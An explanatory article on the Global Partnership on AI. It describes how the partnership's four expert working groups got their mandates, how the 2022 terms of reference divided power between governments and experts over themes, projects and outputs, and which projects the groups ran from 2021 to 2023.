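# The Global Partnership on AI's working groups and how its governing bodies set their mandates

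## How the four working groups were created and what they were asked to do

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative that fourteen countries and the European Union launched on 15 June 2020 to guide the responsible development and use of AI. Governments run it together with experts from industry, universities and civil society. In its first years those experts worked in four groups: Responsible AI, Data Governance, the Future of Work, and Innovation and Commercialization. EU law uses the same abbreviation for a different term, "general-purpose AI".

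The founding countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they and the EU committed themselves to AI that respects human rights and their "shared democratic values". For the meaning of those values, they pointed to the Recommendation on AI of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation for economic cooperation, which contains the OECD AI Principles. Defence and state security were outside GPAI's scope from the start. GPAI (2025) notes in *A Framework Paper for GPAI's Work on Data Governance 2.0* that the terms of reference, GPAI's non-binding governing document, exclude both.

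Canada and France had been working on the idea since a joint statement in June 2018, and they first planned an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The French government's draft fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, already describes most of GPAI's later structure: a yearly high-level meeting, a steering committee, a plenary of experts, working groups and a secretariat. Its working groups differ from GPAI's, however. The draft gives governance, innovation and development as examples, and mentions the future of work, and data and privacy, only as possible subjects for reports.

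*Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice on the website of the French chamber of commerce in Singapore, describes the remaining steps. In October 2019 experts at a forum in Paris discussed possible priority topics, and President Emmanuel Macron announced that the OECD would host the secretariat. In May 2020 the G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership, with an initial focus that included COVID-19. The joint statement, issued a month later, contained the final list of four themes.

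### The bodies and their powers in 2020 and 2021

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes how the members and experts divided the work before the revision of the rules in November 2022.

| Body | Composition or host | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Council (later the Ministerial Council) | Ministers or deputy ministers of all members | Set strategic direction and had the final say, including on membership |
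| Steering Committee | Five government and six non-government representatives | Carried out the Council's direction, developed work plans, established working groups |
| Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG) | All GPAI experts, 100 to 150 people | Wrote annual reports and recommendations from the groups' projects |
| Working groups | Experts from the MEG | Gave expert advice and ran projects in the four areas |
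| Secretariat | The OECD in Paris | Supported the Council and the Steering Committee |
| Centres of Expertise (later Expert Support Centres) | One in Montreal, one in Paris | Supported the MEG and its working groups |

The Montreal centre, known as CEIMIA, supported the working groups on Responsible AI and on Data Governance. The Paris centre, part of the French computer science institute Inria, supported those on the Future of Work and on Innovation and Commercialization.

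Formally, the Steering Committee, in which non-government members had a majority of one, could create working groups, but it did so under the Council's direction. According to GPAI's FAQ, the Council and the Steering Committee together directed the groups' topics, with input from the MEG. Governments also had a strong influence on who the experts were. Members nominated them, although each expert served as an individual and did not represent a country or employer. Candidates could nominate themselves only from 2021, when GPAI admitted 15 this way, and the Steering Committee had to select each of them and the Council had to approve them.

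### Who formed the groups

GPAI's "founding members" "elected to form four Working Groups", according to its 2022 *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*. The origin of these first four groups does not fit the rule that the Steering Committee established working groups.

The documents from the launch support that account. The joint statement names the four themes, and the launch notice from FCC Singapore already divides them between the two centres. The news outlet Science|Business also reported in *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* that the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio would co-chair the group on responsible AI.

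The Steering Committee came months later. The French news site ActuIA dates the official start of both the Committee and the Council to GPAI's first summit, in December 2020. Minutes of the AI Council (2020), an advisory body to the British government, mention on 3 December the "recent election" of UK experts to the Committee. The Council held its first meeting the next day, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. By that time the Responsible AI experts had met five times, hired a consultancy and finished their first report. (They had also set up a "steering committee" of nine volunteers to supervise the consultants, which readers of the early reports should not confuse with GPAI's own.)

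The Committee's power to establish groups could therefore matter only for later additions, and there was little room for those, since GPAI's FAQ presents the four themes as settled for the partnership's "first few years". The Committee's influence is easier to see in the choice of projects. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* on 2021, the group chose its projects for that year after exchanges with the Steering Committee and the Council.

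### The four mandates

The joint statement did little more than name the groups. Their instructions came in a longer text, and two of the groups printed theirs at the back of their first reports under the heading "Illustrative Mandate". Both mandates contain a scope, a list of deliverables for the MEG's first plenary in December 2020, and another list for the medium term. Both describe their contents as a list "to be discussed and prioritized by the working group members".

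Government officials probably wrote these drafts. The Innovation and Commercialization draft still has a bracket labelled "US" in a sentence about pressing shared challenges, containing the words "such as the prevention of future pandemics". Negotiators commonly mark one delegation's proposed wording this way, and someone seems to have forgotten to remove the bracket.

Responsible AI had the broadest task. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) describes it as promoting the "responsible development, use and governance" of AI that puts people at the centre, in line with the UN Sustainable Development Goals. This description isn't limited to a particular sector, technology or kind of harm. The group had 30 members and was co-chaired by Bengio and Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University. They first met on 31 July 2020 to discuss the mandate, and the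 group's timeline shows that it was agreed the same day.

The Data Governance mandate is more specific about what the group works on. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) lists the experts' tasks as gathering evidence, shaping research, running applied projects and giving advice, so that data for AI is "collected, used, shared, archived and deleted" in ways consistent with human rights, inclusion, innovation and economic growth. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute in London and Maja Bogataj Jančič of the Intellectual Property Institute in Slovenia led 27 experts and two observers. GPAI's framework paper attributes the wording of this mandate to the terms of reference. If the terms of reference already contained this wording in 2020, the Data Governance experts received a finished text from the members, while the Responsible AI experts at least discussed theirs. The difference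 may be smaller than it looks, because a group that agrees its mandate at a first meeting may simply be accepting a draft.

The Future of Work group's mandate was to analyse how AI can "empower workers and increase productivity", and to study how workers and employers can prepare for change while preserving job quality, inclusiveness, health and safety. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) lists 27 experts under Wilhelm Bauer of the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering in Germany and Yuko Harayama of the Japanese research institute RIKEN.

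This group's report also shows how much freedom the word "illustrative" gave. The draft asked for two things by December: a collection of real cases of AI in companies, and an assessment of AI-based methods for training workers. Seven more items followed for the medium term. The experts formed six sub-groups, which covered the two urgent items and the first four of the seven:

- collaboration between humans and machines;
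- bias;
- working conditions;
- a "living lab" for trying out AI at work.

The members had proposed the tasks, and the experts decided which to take up first. They formed no sub-group for the last three, which included a review of whether private-sector experiments would carry over to public employment and social services. By November the experts had collected 53 cases.

The Innovation and Commercialization group's mandate stayed closer to its draft. GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Groupe Report* (2020) describes a group of 30 experts led by Françoise Soulié-Fogelman of Hub France IA, a French industry association, and Jean-François Gagné, head of the Canadian company Element AI. They were asked to recommend "practical tools and methods" that help firms and research organisations collaborate across borders, turn research into products and bring those products to market, with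 special attention to small and medium-sized companies. In the first years they could concentrate on trust in commercial AI systems.

The draft set three questions for December: what new business models AI makes possible, what the private sector could do to promote AI, and what governments should and should not do. The experts assigned a sub-group to each question. A fourth sub-group, on intellectual property, took up an item from the medium-term list and planned its first results for 2021.

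The report's opening pages restate the scope without the American wording about pandemics. The draft calls trustworthiness over a product's whole life one of the key challenges in bringing AI research to market, but the body of the report says only that "many argue" this. Either the experts edited their instructions or they were working from a later draft.

### The overlap between Data Governance and Responsible AI

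GPAI's framework paper describes the mandates of two of the four groups, Data Governance and Responsible AI, as closely related and overlapping to some degree. The paper distinguishes them by the work they cover. Data Governance deals with how people collect and manage data, and with those whom the data describes or whom its use may affect. Responsible AI deals with which datasets developers then use, how they build the system, and whether it works without undue bias.

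Suppose a company trains a recruitment system on old job applications. The Data Governance group would consider whether the applicants agreed to this use and have any say in it, while the Responsible AI group would consider whether the finished system treats women unfairly. But if it does, this may well be because most of the old applications came from men, in which case the system's unfairness comes from a fault in the data.

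The division between Responsible AI and Data Governance was least clear on bias. The framework paper uses bias as the example of a Responsible AI concern, but GPAI's 2020 report on data governance lists techniques for detecting and correcting it among the technical approaches the Data Governance experts meant to pursue. The Future of Work group also had its own sub-group on bias. To deal with the overlap, Responsible AI undertook to work with Data Governance wherever their projects had something in common, and Data Governance offered to lend its experts to the other groups. Two years later, the GPAI experts' annual report still described the division between Responsible AI and Data Governance in much the same terms.

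### The subgroup on AI and pandemic response

The first addition to the original mandates came in July 2020, within weeks of the launch, when a subgroup on AI and pandemic response was formed under the Responsible AI group. The joint statement had asked GPAI's experts to investigate, in the short term, how AI could help countries respond to and recover from COVID-19, and this task did not clearly fit any of the four groups.

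Sources differ slightly on who asked for the pandemic response group. GPAI's report on Responsible AI and the co-chairs' blog post *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's Pandemic Response* attribute the invitation to "the GPAI Task Force", while GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021) attributes the request to GPAI's members. The two versions are compatible if the Task Force was a preparatory body of the founding governments. This seems likely because it does not appear in the FAQ or in the November 2020 organisation chart in GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020). In either case, the request cannot have come through the Steering Committee, which did not yet exist.

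GPAI's *Ai & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) describes the subgroup's task as promoting the "responsible development and use of AI-enabled solutions" against COVID-19 and any later pandemic. In practice this meant getting researchers to share methods, code and validated data quickly and openly, while protecting rights and privacy. The joint statement had mentioned only COVID-19, not future pandemics.

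It is hard to tell how much of this wording came from the experts themselves. They discussed the mandate at their first meeting, on 20 August 2020, and their 2021 report describes it as defined by the subgroup. But almost the same wording appears in the Responsible AI group's account of what the Task Force had invited it to do. The governments certainly chose the subject, and the experts may have done little more than adopt the text that came with it.

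The subgroup had 21 members, most of them from technical fields. Its co-chairs were Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and a member of the Responsible AI group, and Paul Suetens of KU Leuven in Belgium, who was not a member of that group. The subgroup's status was never quite clear. In their first report, the co-chairs counted it among GPAI's "five expert working groups" but said in the same sentence that it reported to Responsible AI. By 2021 it was calling itself a working group.

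The subgroup's urgent task also put it at odds with some of the thinking in the Data Governance group. In its 2020 report, the subgroup complained that "insisting on privacy" had led to missed opportunities, and proposed that the two groups work out a better balance between privacy and using health data to save lives.

GPAI merged the subgroup into the Responsible AI group in February 2022. The subgroup's projects moved there too, according to the OECD's page *Working Group on Responsible AI*, and the larger group was still publishing work on pandemic models in November 2024.

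## How themes, work plans and projects were approved

GPAI's Council approved new rules for the partnership, the *Terms of Reference* (2022), in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, nine months after GPAI merged the pandemic subgroup into Responsible AI. The rules set separate procedures for the themes of the experts' work, their projects and their finished outputs, and gave governments much less control over the outputs than over the themes and projects.

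The ministers' declaration from the Tokyo summit (GPAI, 2022) says the revision was meant to strengthen dialogue between members and experts and to provide a way to finance projects. It does not mention that the revision also moved powers from the Steering Committee to the Executive Council, a body made up only of governments. Working-level representatives of all members met in this council three times a year. The ministers, now called the Ministerial Council, met once a year, too seldom to supervise individual projects.

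The 2022 terms of reference do not name the four working groups, state their purposes or include a procedure for rewriting their mandates. According to GPAI's framework paper, the Data Governance mandate came from the terms of reference. If so, the wording must have been in an earlier version. After the 2022 revision, governments could steer an existing group mainly through its yearly themes and projects. All the groups were also limited to work on applying AI and the OECD principles, leaving "high-level AI norms or policy" to others.

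### Themes

A theme was a new or continuing subject for the experts' work in the following year. The MEG first proposed themes, and a government then turned the proposal into a draft.

The government serving as Incoming Support Chair was responsible for drafting the next year's themes. Three members led the Council at any time, and each normally spent one year as Incoming Support Chair, the next as Lead Chair and a third as Outgoing Support Chair. The country that drafted the themes would therefore usually be leading GPAI when the experts worked on them. For example, members elected India as Incoming Chair for 2023, so India was responsible for drafting the 2024 themes.

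The draft went to the Executive Council, which discussed it and submitted a final proposal to the Ministerial Council for approval. Ministers also had to approve the continuation of existing themes.

The experts' proposal carried less weight at each stage of approval. The Incoming Support Chair had to consult the other two chairs and write the draft "on the basis of" the MEG's themes and GPAI's broader work. The Executive Council only had to take the MEG's themes "into account". Neither had to give the experts a reason for dropping a theme or consult them on the final list.

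### Projects and the Work Plan

The experts had a stronger position on projects, because the proposals came from the working groups. The procedure had four steps:

1. The Steering Committee, in consultation with the Executive Council, wrote guidance for the groups on developing proposals.
2. Each group proposed its projects for the year.
3. The Committee compiled the proposals into a Work Plan. If it wanted to change a project, it had to consult the group that had proposed it.
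4. The Executive Council approved the projects by approving the Work Plan.

The Committee had to consult the groups, but it could make a change over their objections. The terms leave open whether the Executive Council could remove one project and approve the rest, and they do not require it to consult the group first. This may have mattered little in practice, because the government representatives on the Committee were supposed to gather the views of all members. A project that many governments disliked could therefore be dropped before the Work Plan reached the Executive Council.

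The terms set few criteria for projects, which had to follow the members' priorities and, where appropriate, be usable in different countries. GPAI's annual expert report for 2022 lists more detailed criteria, which the Steering Committee and the Council had used for that year's projects under the earlier rules. Projects had to be practical, collaborative, scalable and ambitious, fit GPAI's principles and mandate, and respond to the Council's priorities. Almost any serious proposal could meet most of these criteria. The requirement to respond to the Council's priorities gave governments the clearest grounds for refusing a project.

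A yearly plan was also slow for this field. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days after the Tokyo meeting, when the proposals for 2023 were already written. By late 2023 the Steering Committee and the Executive Council had agreed on an expedited process for approving projects. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) explains how it would apply to five ideas from a workshop of members and experts. If a member government wanted to adopt one of them, GPAI would start the process and issue an open call for experts to form a team. The ordinary procedure began instead with a proposal from a working group.

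### Outputs

Once the Executive Council had approved a project, the working group chose at least three GPAI experts to lead it. All the leads had to approve the resulting report, dataset or tool before it could be published. The published output had to name every expert who had approved it and describe any contributions from outside people or organisations.

Governments could see the work before it was finished. The groups sent drafts or progress reports to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council "for consultation and comments" and were expected to hold workshops for interested members. The MEG reviewed the outputs before they went to the Council, although the terms do not specify what would happen if it found fault with one. Finally, the Ministerial Council "welcomes and discusses" the outputs.

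Governments therefore approved projects but not findings. The terms make outputs the "sole responsibility" of the working group's experts and give neither Council the power to approve or reject a conclusion. Ministers who wanted to support a conclusion could issue their own statement or recommendation based on the experts' work. In their Tokyo declaration, the ministers "welcome" the experts' contributions but only "take note of" their recommendations, a phrase diplomats use to avoid either accepting or rejecting something.

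Governments still had ways to influence the content. A group that hoped to continue its project had good reason to take their comments seriously, because the Executive Council would also decide on the next Work Plan. The Council also wrote the branding and communications policy for all outputs, and had to consider "reputational risk" when doing so. Inma Martinez, who chaired the MEG, said at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in October 2023 that the experts "serve at the pleasure of the members", but that the members give them the flexibility to propose approaches (transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI*, 2023).

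Because the experts alone were responsible for their findings, every output had to carry a disclaimer identifying whose views it represented. The practice was older than the rule. In its November 2020 report on data governance, GPAI already describes the contents as the personal opinions of its experts, which do not necessarily reflect the views of their organisations, GPAI, the OECD or their members. (The same notice attributes the report to the Responsible AI group, presumably because someone copied it from that group's report.)

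The 2022 terms added a stricter disclaimer about the OECD, requiring outputs to state that GPAI was a separate entity and that the opinions in them "do not reflect" the views of the OECD or its members. The annual expert reports for 2022 and 2023 both contain this disclaimer, but they keep the softer wording that the report "does not necessarily reflect" the views of GPAI and its members. The OECD had a practical reason to want more distance because it hosted GPAI's secretariat, and readers could easily have mistaken a working group's report for an OECD report.

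A reader of such a report could assume that GPAI's members had agreed to the project, but the disclaimer left open whether they agreed with its recommendations.

### Creating and closing groups

In November 2022 the Executive Council took over from the Steering Committee the power to establish, maintain and discontinue working groups, acting "on the proposal of" the Committee. Read literally, this means that governments could not close a group through the Executive Council without a proposal from the Steering Committee, where experts held half the seats.

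An FAQ about GPAI on an Indian government website does not fully reflect the change. It describes the Executive Council and other parts of the 2022 structure, but still lists the "establishment of working groups" among the Steering Committee's tasks, probably because the phrase was left over from an older description.

The Committee lost influence over membership as well. In 2021, according to GPAI's FAQ, it assessed countries that applied to join and made recommendations to the Council. Under the new terms, the Executive Council took over both tasks, and the Committee could only share its views.

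The Committee kept a larger role in choosing experts. It recommended candidates to the Executive Council, which appointed them for three years, and the Committee then assigned them to the working groups. Each member government could nominate up to three experts, and the total number of experts could not exceed six times the number of members. GPAI had 29 members in October 2023, so it could have at most 174 experts, of whom governments could nominate up to 87, or half. The Committee and the Council were both supposed to keep a balance between government nominees and experts who had nominated themselves.

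### Voting

The revision also gave governments one more seat on the Steering Committee, which then had six government representatives and six experts. Three of the government seats belonged to the countries chairing the Council. The Executive Council filled the other three, one of which it had to give to an emerging or developing country. The six experts were the chair of the MEG and one representative each from science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations.

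Most decisions in GPAI required a two-thirds majority, with some exceptions:

| Decision | Who decided | What was required |
|---|---|---|
| Themes for the following year | Ministerial Council | Two-thirds majority |
| Sending the Work Plan to the Executive Council | Steering Committee | Two-thirds majority |
| Final approval of the Work Plan | Executive Council | Two-thirds majority |
| Creating or closing a working group | Executive Council, on the Committee's proposal | Two-thirds majority |
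| Proposing a project | Working group | Two-thirds majority |
| Approving a finished output | Project leads | Agreement of all leads |
| Significant outside support for a project | No vote | No objection from any member |
| Changing the terms of reference | Ministerial Council | Two-thirds majority |

The two Councils and the Steering Committee voted on a proposal only if someone objected. They could also decide in writing, in which case participants normally had two weeks to object, and the proposal passed if nobody did.

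If the Steering Committee disagreed about a project in the Work Plan and all twelve participants voted, a two-thirds majority would require eight votes. To win, the six government representatives would need votes from at least two of the six experts, and vice versa. Five votes against would be enough to block a decision, so either group could do so alone.

Six of the old Committee's eleven members came from outside government. If a simple majority was enough, those six could outvote the governments, and the revision ended that. But if the two-thirds rule already applied, they already needed two government votes to reach the required eight. In that case the extra government seat mattered mainly to the governments, which had needed three non-government votes and now needed only two.

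Empty seats could upset this balance. Under the terms, a seat stayed vacant when there were too few nominations, but the terms do not specify whether the two-thirds majority was of all seats or only of those present or voting. If three expert seats were vacant and only filled seats counted, a decision would need six of the nine remaining participants, so the governments could decide alone.

Experts had no vote in either Council. They could attend as observers if the Council invited them, and speak if the chair asked them to. With 29 members, a contested Work Plan needed 20 votes in the Executive Council if every member voted, so it took ten governments to block it. The Executive Council had to review the terms of reference at least every three years and consult the Steering Committee when it did, but only ministers could approve a change.

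In their November 2022 annual report, the experts welcomed the revision's commitment to "meaningful collaboration" with the members and said they looked forward to practical steps.

### Project funding and the single-member objection

The Executive Council's approval did not guarantee funding for a project. Members were expected to pay for the secretariat in equal shares, but they could choose whether to contribute to projects. GPAI did not pay the experts for their work.

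The revision provided for a common pool of seed funding, which the secretariat would manage once the Executive Council had developed rules for it. Contributions to the pool were also optional. Ministers in Tokyo called it the "proposed pooled fund". Almost a year later, Alan Paic, the head of the secretariat, still described it as a future addition. He told the Internet Governance Forum that the pool was "going to" complement the baseline budget from France and Canada, according to Digital Watch's transcript.

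The baseline did not cover new projects. In their 2023 report, GPAI's experts said that the new proposals for 2024 needed additional funding, and they invited member governments to adopt them. A government willing to pay could therefore help decide which approved projects went ahead. A year earlier, the experts had also recommended that members adopt projects from the 2023 Work Plan by joining the projects' steering groups or supporting their expansion.

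Governments and other contributors could also support individual projects with money or in kind, including through the Expert Support Centres in Montreal and Paris. National AI institutes could offer expertise, administrative help and, according to Paic, computing power and data, but the Executive Council had to approve their role in each project. To stop sponsors from reshaping projects, the terms made the secretariat and the Support Centres responsible for ensuring the work still matched the approved proposal.

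The strictest control applied to significant outside collaborations that a Support Centre arranged for a project. The Centre had to inform the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance, and any member government could block the collaboration by objecting, without giving a reason or winning a vote. Experts on the Committee received the same information but had no equivalent right to object under the terms.

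One government can refuse a private foundation's money for a project on its own, but it needs the votes of nine others to keep the project out of the Work Plan. For example, if a foundation offered to pay for most of a working group's study of how delivery companies use AI to manage their drivers, a government that disliked the study could refuse the money. The project would remain approved, and the experts would have to find another sponsor or do the work with what was left of the French and Canadian budget.

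## How the governing bodies steered the groups from 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, governments mostly chose the broad subjects and the experts designed the projects. The main exceptions were that the Steering Committee assigned education and training to the Future of Work group for 2023, and that US members asked for a quick response on generative AI, outside the yearly plan.

GPAI's 2022 report on responsible AI lists the Council's three priorities for that year: climate change and biodiversity, health (including preparation for pandemics), and the effect of AI on human rights, with a focus on gender equality and inclusion.

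These priorities influenced some groups much more than others. In their 2022 annual report to GPAI, the experts explained how each of the year's 13 projects served GPAI's priorities. They cited at least one of the Council's three priorities for all seven projects from Responsible AI and Data Governance. They cited none of the three for the six projects from Future of Work and Innovation and Commercialization, and referred instead to the OECD principles, GPAI's mission or general aims such as economic growth. Each pair of groups had its own support centre, so the contrast may partly reflect how the centres' staff filled in the form. But it also fits the projects themselves, since a website that matches small companies with AI suppliers, for example, has no obvious connection to climate, health or human rights.

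### Responsible AI

At the end of 2020 the Responsible AI experts created five internal committees. Four worked on subjects linked to the UN Sustainable Development Goals: drug discovery, climate and biodiversity, education, and social media. The fifth covered methods of governance, such as certifying and auditing AI systems. According to GPAI's 2021 report on responsible AI, the group then took up climate and social media as its own projects, ran the drug discovery project with the pandemic subgroup, and postponed work on education and governance.

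The experts may have influenced the Council's priorities as well as followed them. Their social media project later counted as work on human rights, but the committee on social media existed before the human rights priority, which GPAI's annual expert report for 2023 dates to 2021.

In 2022 the group described a three-year pattern that it had noticed in its projects and that no governing body had prescribed. Its experts defined a problem in the first year, studied it in more depth in the second, and looked for partners to put the results into practice in the third.

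The climate project followed the pattern closely. In 2021 the experts worked with two specialist organisations, Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate, to publish recommendations for governments. In 2022 they worked with the OECD on measuring AI's own environmental impact, wrote a guide to help electricity companies prepare for AI, and extended the project to biodiversity. For 2023 they planned to develop prototypes and seek outside funding.

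The social media project was harder to put into practice. In 2021 the experts reviewed studies of whether recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, lead people towards harmful content, and found contradictory results. Outside researchers could not properly test cause and effect, because that requires giving different groups of users different versions of the algorithm and comparing how they behave. Social media companies routinely run such experiments to increase engagement. The experts proposed that governments work with the companies to use the same method to study users' attitudes to terrorist and violent extremist content.

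New Zealand was closely involved in the social media project from the start. Two of the project's three leaders in 2021 worked at New Zealand universities, and the country's government invited a social media company to take part. In 2022 the experts spoke to several companies. According to GPAI, these discussions led to a pilot involving Twitter, Microsoft, the governments of New Zealand and the United States, and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. The partners announced it at a summit of the Christchurch Call, a commitment by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist content online. The experts still hoped to carry out their own study in 2023. The 2024 Work Plan included both the climate and social media projects, then in their fourth year.

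The group had agreed with the Steering Committee to continue both projects in 2022. It also promised to develop a "broader vision" of its mandate that year, but its next report gave the same mandate and repeated the promise, still with 2022 as the date.

The experts wrote proposals for the 2023 Work Plan in March 2022, based on the Council's priorities, and submitted them on 29 April, almost seven months before the Tokyo summit. One of the three new proposals, on diversity and gender equality in AI, responded directly to the human rights priority. Another was a "sandbox", a simulated environment in which public bodies could test and audit AI systems as part of procurement. It addressed the kind of question the governance committee had been created to study. The third was a competition and fund for responsible AI projects.

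### Data Governance

The Data Governance experts published a research agenda with seven project ideas in 2021. Two projects that combined parts of these ideas won approval, according to GPAI's 2021 report on data governance. One concerned data trusts, organisations whose independent trustees have a legal duty to the people whose data they manage. The other concerned data justice, which covers whether communities are fairly represented in data, benefit from its use and have their privacy protected. The British government's Office for AI added significant funding to the Montreal centre's seed money for both projects.

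Because climate change was a Council priority, the experts explored how data trusts could help address it in 2022. From a long list of possible uses, they chose three: cycling in London, small farms in India, and people displaced by climate change in Peru. GPAI's 2022 report on data governance describes how they assessed whether a trust could work in each place, looking at local laws, funding, leadership and demand for the data. They judged only the London case favorably. In the other two, they doubted that people had the legal rights over data that a trust needs.

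The Council's priority determined where the experts tested data trusts. The results led them to recommend a wider range of "data institutions", including ones without trustees, and to begin a new study of people displaced around Lake Chad.

The group worked on data justice with the Alan Turing Institute in London and 12 partner organisations from low- and middle-income countries. In March 2022 they published guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. The experts later condensed these into two short primers and a ten-page policy brief. They wanted governments to recognise collective and indigenous rights over data as well as individual privacy. One of their two new projects for 2023 dealt with rights in data that several parties help to produce, such as what a farmer generates by driving a manufacturer's connected tractor. The other was meant to help governments decide whether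 and how to share their own data with AI developers.

The group's third project in 2022 was on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while limiting what they can learn about individuals. The idea came from the experts. GPAI (2020) had listed these technologies in its summary of the group's first framework, and the project began in April 2022. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body with a representative among the group's experts, then provided funding.

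For their first demonstration, the experts chose pandemic models that would use detailed data on individuals' movements. The choice served the Council's health priority and responded in a practical way to the pandemic subgroup's earlier complaint about privacy.

### Innovation and Commercialization

The Innovation and Commercialization group changed direction least. Its original mandate emphasized small and medium-sized companies, which remained its main subject. The group also had far more members from industry than the others. According to the *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2025), 19 of its 42 experts came from industry, compared with about one in eight in Data Governance and one in ten in Responsible AI.

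Its largest project was an online portal where small companies could look up examples from similar businesses, assess their own readiness to use AI and find a supplier. AI Singapore, a national AI programme led by the group's co-chair Laurence Liew, provided technical support. GPAI reported in 2022 that France, Germany, Poland and Singapore had tested the portal. The group was also adapting it for farming.

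The intellectual property project grew out of the sub-group the experts formed in 2020. They first wrote a basic guide for start-ups and then studied standard contracts for sharing data, similar to open-source software licences.

These three projects continued in 2023, and the group added a fourth, on how countries could regulate AI without holding back innovation. Its topic was close to the 2020 draft mandate's question about the role of governments. The 2024 Work Plan included all four projects. The only obvious steering from governments came at the beginning, through the draft mandate.

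### The education and training assignment

The Future of Work group's projects also developed from its 2020 draft mandate. Its collection of real workplace cases grew from 53 to almost 140 by late 2022, partly because students interviewed companies for the experts. The sub-group on a "living lab" became a project to build an online platform where workers could try out AI.

A third project, AI for Fair Work, produced ten principles on matters such as safety, fair decisions and workers' collective voice. The researchers interviewed 21 people from organisations and companies around the world, held a focus group, and then surveyed 117 more stakeholders. The experts planned to use the principles in 2023 to score at least four large employers.

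In GPAI's 2022 report on the future of work, the co-chairs wrote that the Steering Committee had "expressly designated" their group to carry out new projects on education and training in 2023. The wording is milder elsewhere in the report, where the Committee "encourages" projects on the training people need for future jobs and on how AI can support that training. The group also added education and training to its mandate statement. The Responsible AI and Data Governance groups kept their earlier wording, so this is the clearest case of a governing body widening a group's remit.

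The change was modest, because the 2020 draft mandate already included training and the group had a committee on the subject. But the assignment gave training more weight and settled which group would work on education. Responsible AI had considered doing so in 2020 but hadn't started a project.

Non-government members still held a majority of the Committee's seats when it gave its guidance, before the revision of November 2022, so the assignment was not a case of governments overruling experts.

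The group responded with two new projects. One, XAI for Education, was to develop courses for healthcare workers on what AI could do in their jobs and the ethical problems it might cause. ("XAI" means explainable AI, methods that help people understand why a system made a decision.) One partner was a research institute in Bologna directed by Michela Milano, who also led the group's committee on training.

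The other new project, CAST, had a weaker link to education. It was a framework to help companies design AI systems responsibly, and its developers had begun it independently of GPAI. They planned to publish teaching materials online, but the main purpose was better engineering. The experts seem to have used the assignment partly to find a place for work that already interested them.

They also made small changes to their existing projects. Training became the last of six objectives for the collection of workplace cases, and the online platform was to include learning resources. The plans for AI for Fair Work include no specific training activity.

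### Generative AI and the Innovation Workshop

The table shows the projects the groups proposed for 2023 and which of them are missing from the 2024 Work Plan. Some of the others continued under new names.

| Working group | Continued from 2022 | New in 2023 | Not listed for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Climate and biodiversity; social media | Diversity and gender equality; procurement sandbox; competition and fund | Procurement sandbox |
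| Data Governance | Privacy-enhancing technologies; data institutions | Rights in jointly produced data; government data for AI | Privacy-enhancing technologies; data institutions |
| Future of Work | Workplace cases; AI for Fair Work; living lab | XAI for Education; CAST | Workplace cases; living lab; XAI for Education |
| Innovation and Commercialization | Small companies; intellectual property; farming | Innovation and regulation | None |

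None of the 18 projects was mainly about generative AI, although the experts had warned in their annual report to GPAI for 2022 that large language models were opaque and hard to control and could be used for fraud and misinformation. They also pointed out that most of the research was taking place inside companies, because few others could afford the computing power.

After the release of ChatGPT, GPAI members from the United States asked for a quick analysis of the new risks. Martinez, the MEG's chair, discussed the request with the working groups' co-chairs and the support centres in January 2023 and proposed a meeting of experts and governments. She wrote in GPAI's 2023 annual expert report that the MEG could react because she had a direct relationship with one of the members. Using this contact was faster than following the formal procedure for themes and projects.

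The meeting, which GPAI called a Town Hall, took place on 15 May 2023. Members asked the experts about copyright, gaps in regulation, threats to democracy and who should be liable when AI causes harm. Less than a week later, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and called on GPAI to carry out practical projects on generative AI. The Town Hall led to the proposal for SAFE, a project on the safety of generative AI and the first to involve all four working groups.

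Governments and experts then designed projects together at a workshop in Montreal on 25 and 26 September. The idea came from the Montreal centre, which had suggested it in previous years. Martinez wrote that the MEG and the support centres "fought hard" for it.

The organisers first surveyed members about their needs. At the workshop, mixed teams of officials and experts discussed many problems, chose the most important ones, and then did the same with solutions. One set of teams worked on governing generative AI and another on reducing its harmful effects. The organisers cancelled a planned third set on climate change because too few people were interested, even though climate was one of the members' priorities.

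According to GPAI, 80 people from 18 countries took part and proposed 44 initiatives. The 2024 Work Plan contained 25 projects, 12 of them new. Five of the new ones appeared under the workshop's name:

- coordinating access to computing power;
- an academy to teach the public and AI specialists about safe AI;
- audits of whether AI developers follow safety codes;
- an online space for collaboration within GPAI;
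- the use of AI against climate change, despite the cancelled sessions.

The teams in Montreal had proposed at least seven separate schemes for AI education, including a youth programme and a platform for retraining workers. The experts combined them into one project, the academy. The academy, which had no budget yet, would bring together existing teachers and course creators and commission short videos on neglected subjects.

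Generative AI also changed the Future of Work group's plans. Three of its four new projects for 2024 were about generative AI, including one on the technology's effects on jobs in South America. The fourth, on AI literacy for factory workers, was closer to what the Steering Committee had asked for.

### The ministers' themes

The ministers' Tokyo declaration, as published by ActuIA, begins with general commitments. It reaffirms the OECD principles and opposes the "illegal and irresponsible use" of AI. The experts' report for 2023 names four priorities that members had identified: a resilient society, climate change, human rights and global health. Ministers had probably approved these in Tokyo as the themes for 2023. The resilient society was new, and the other three continued the Council's earlier priorities.

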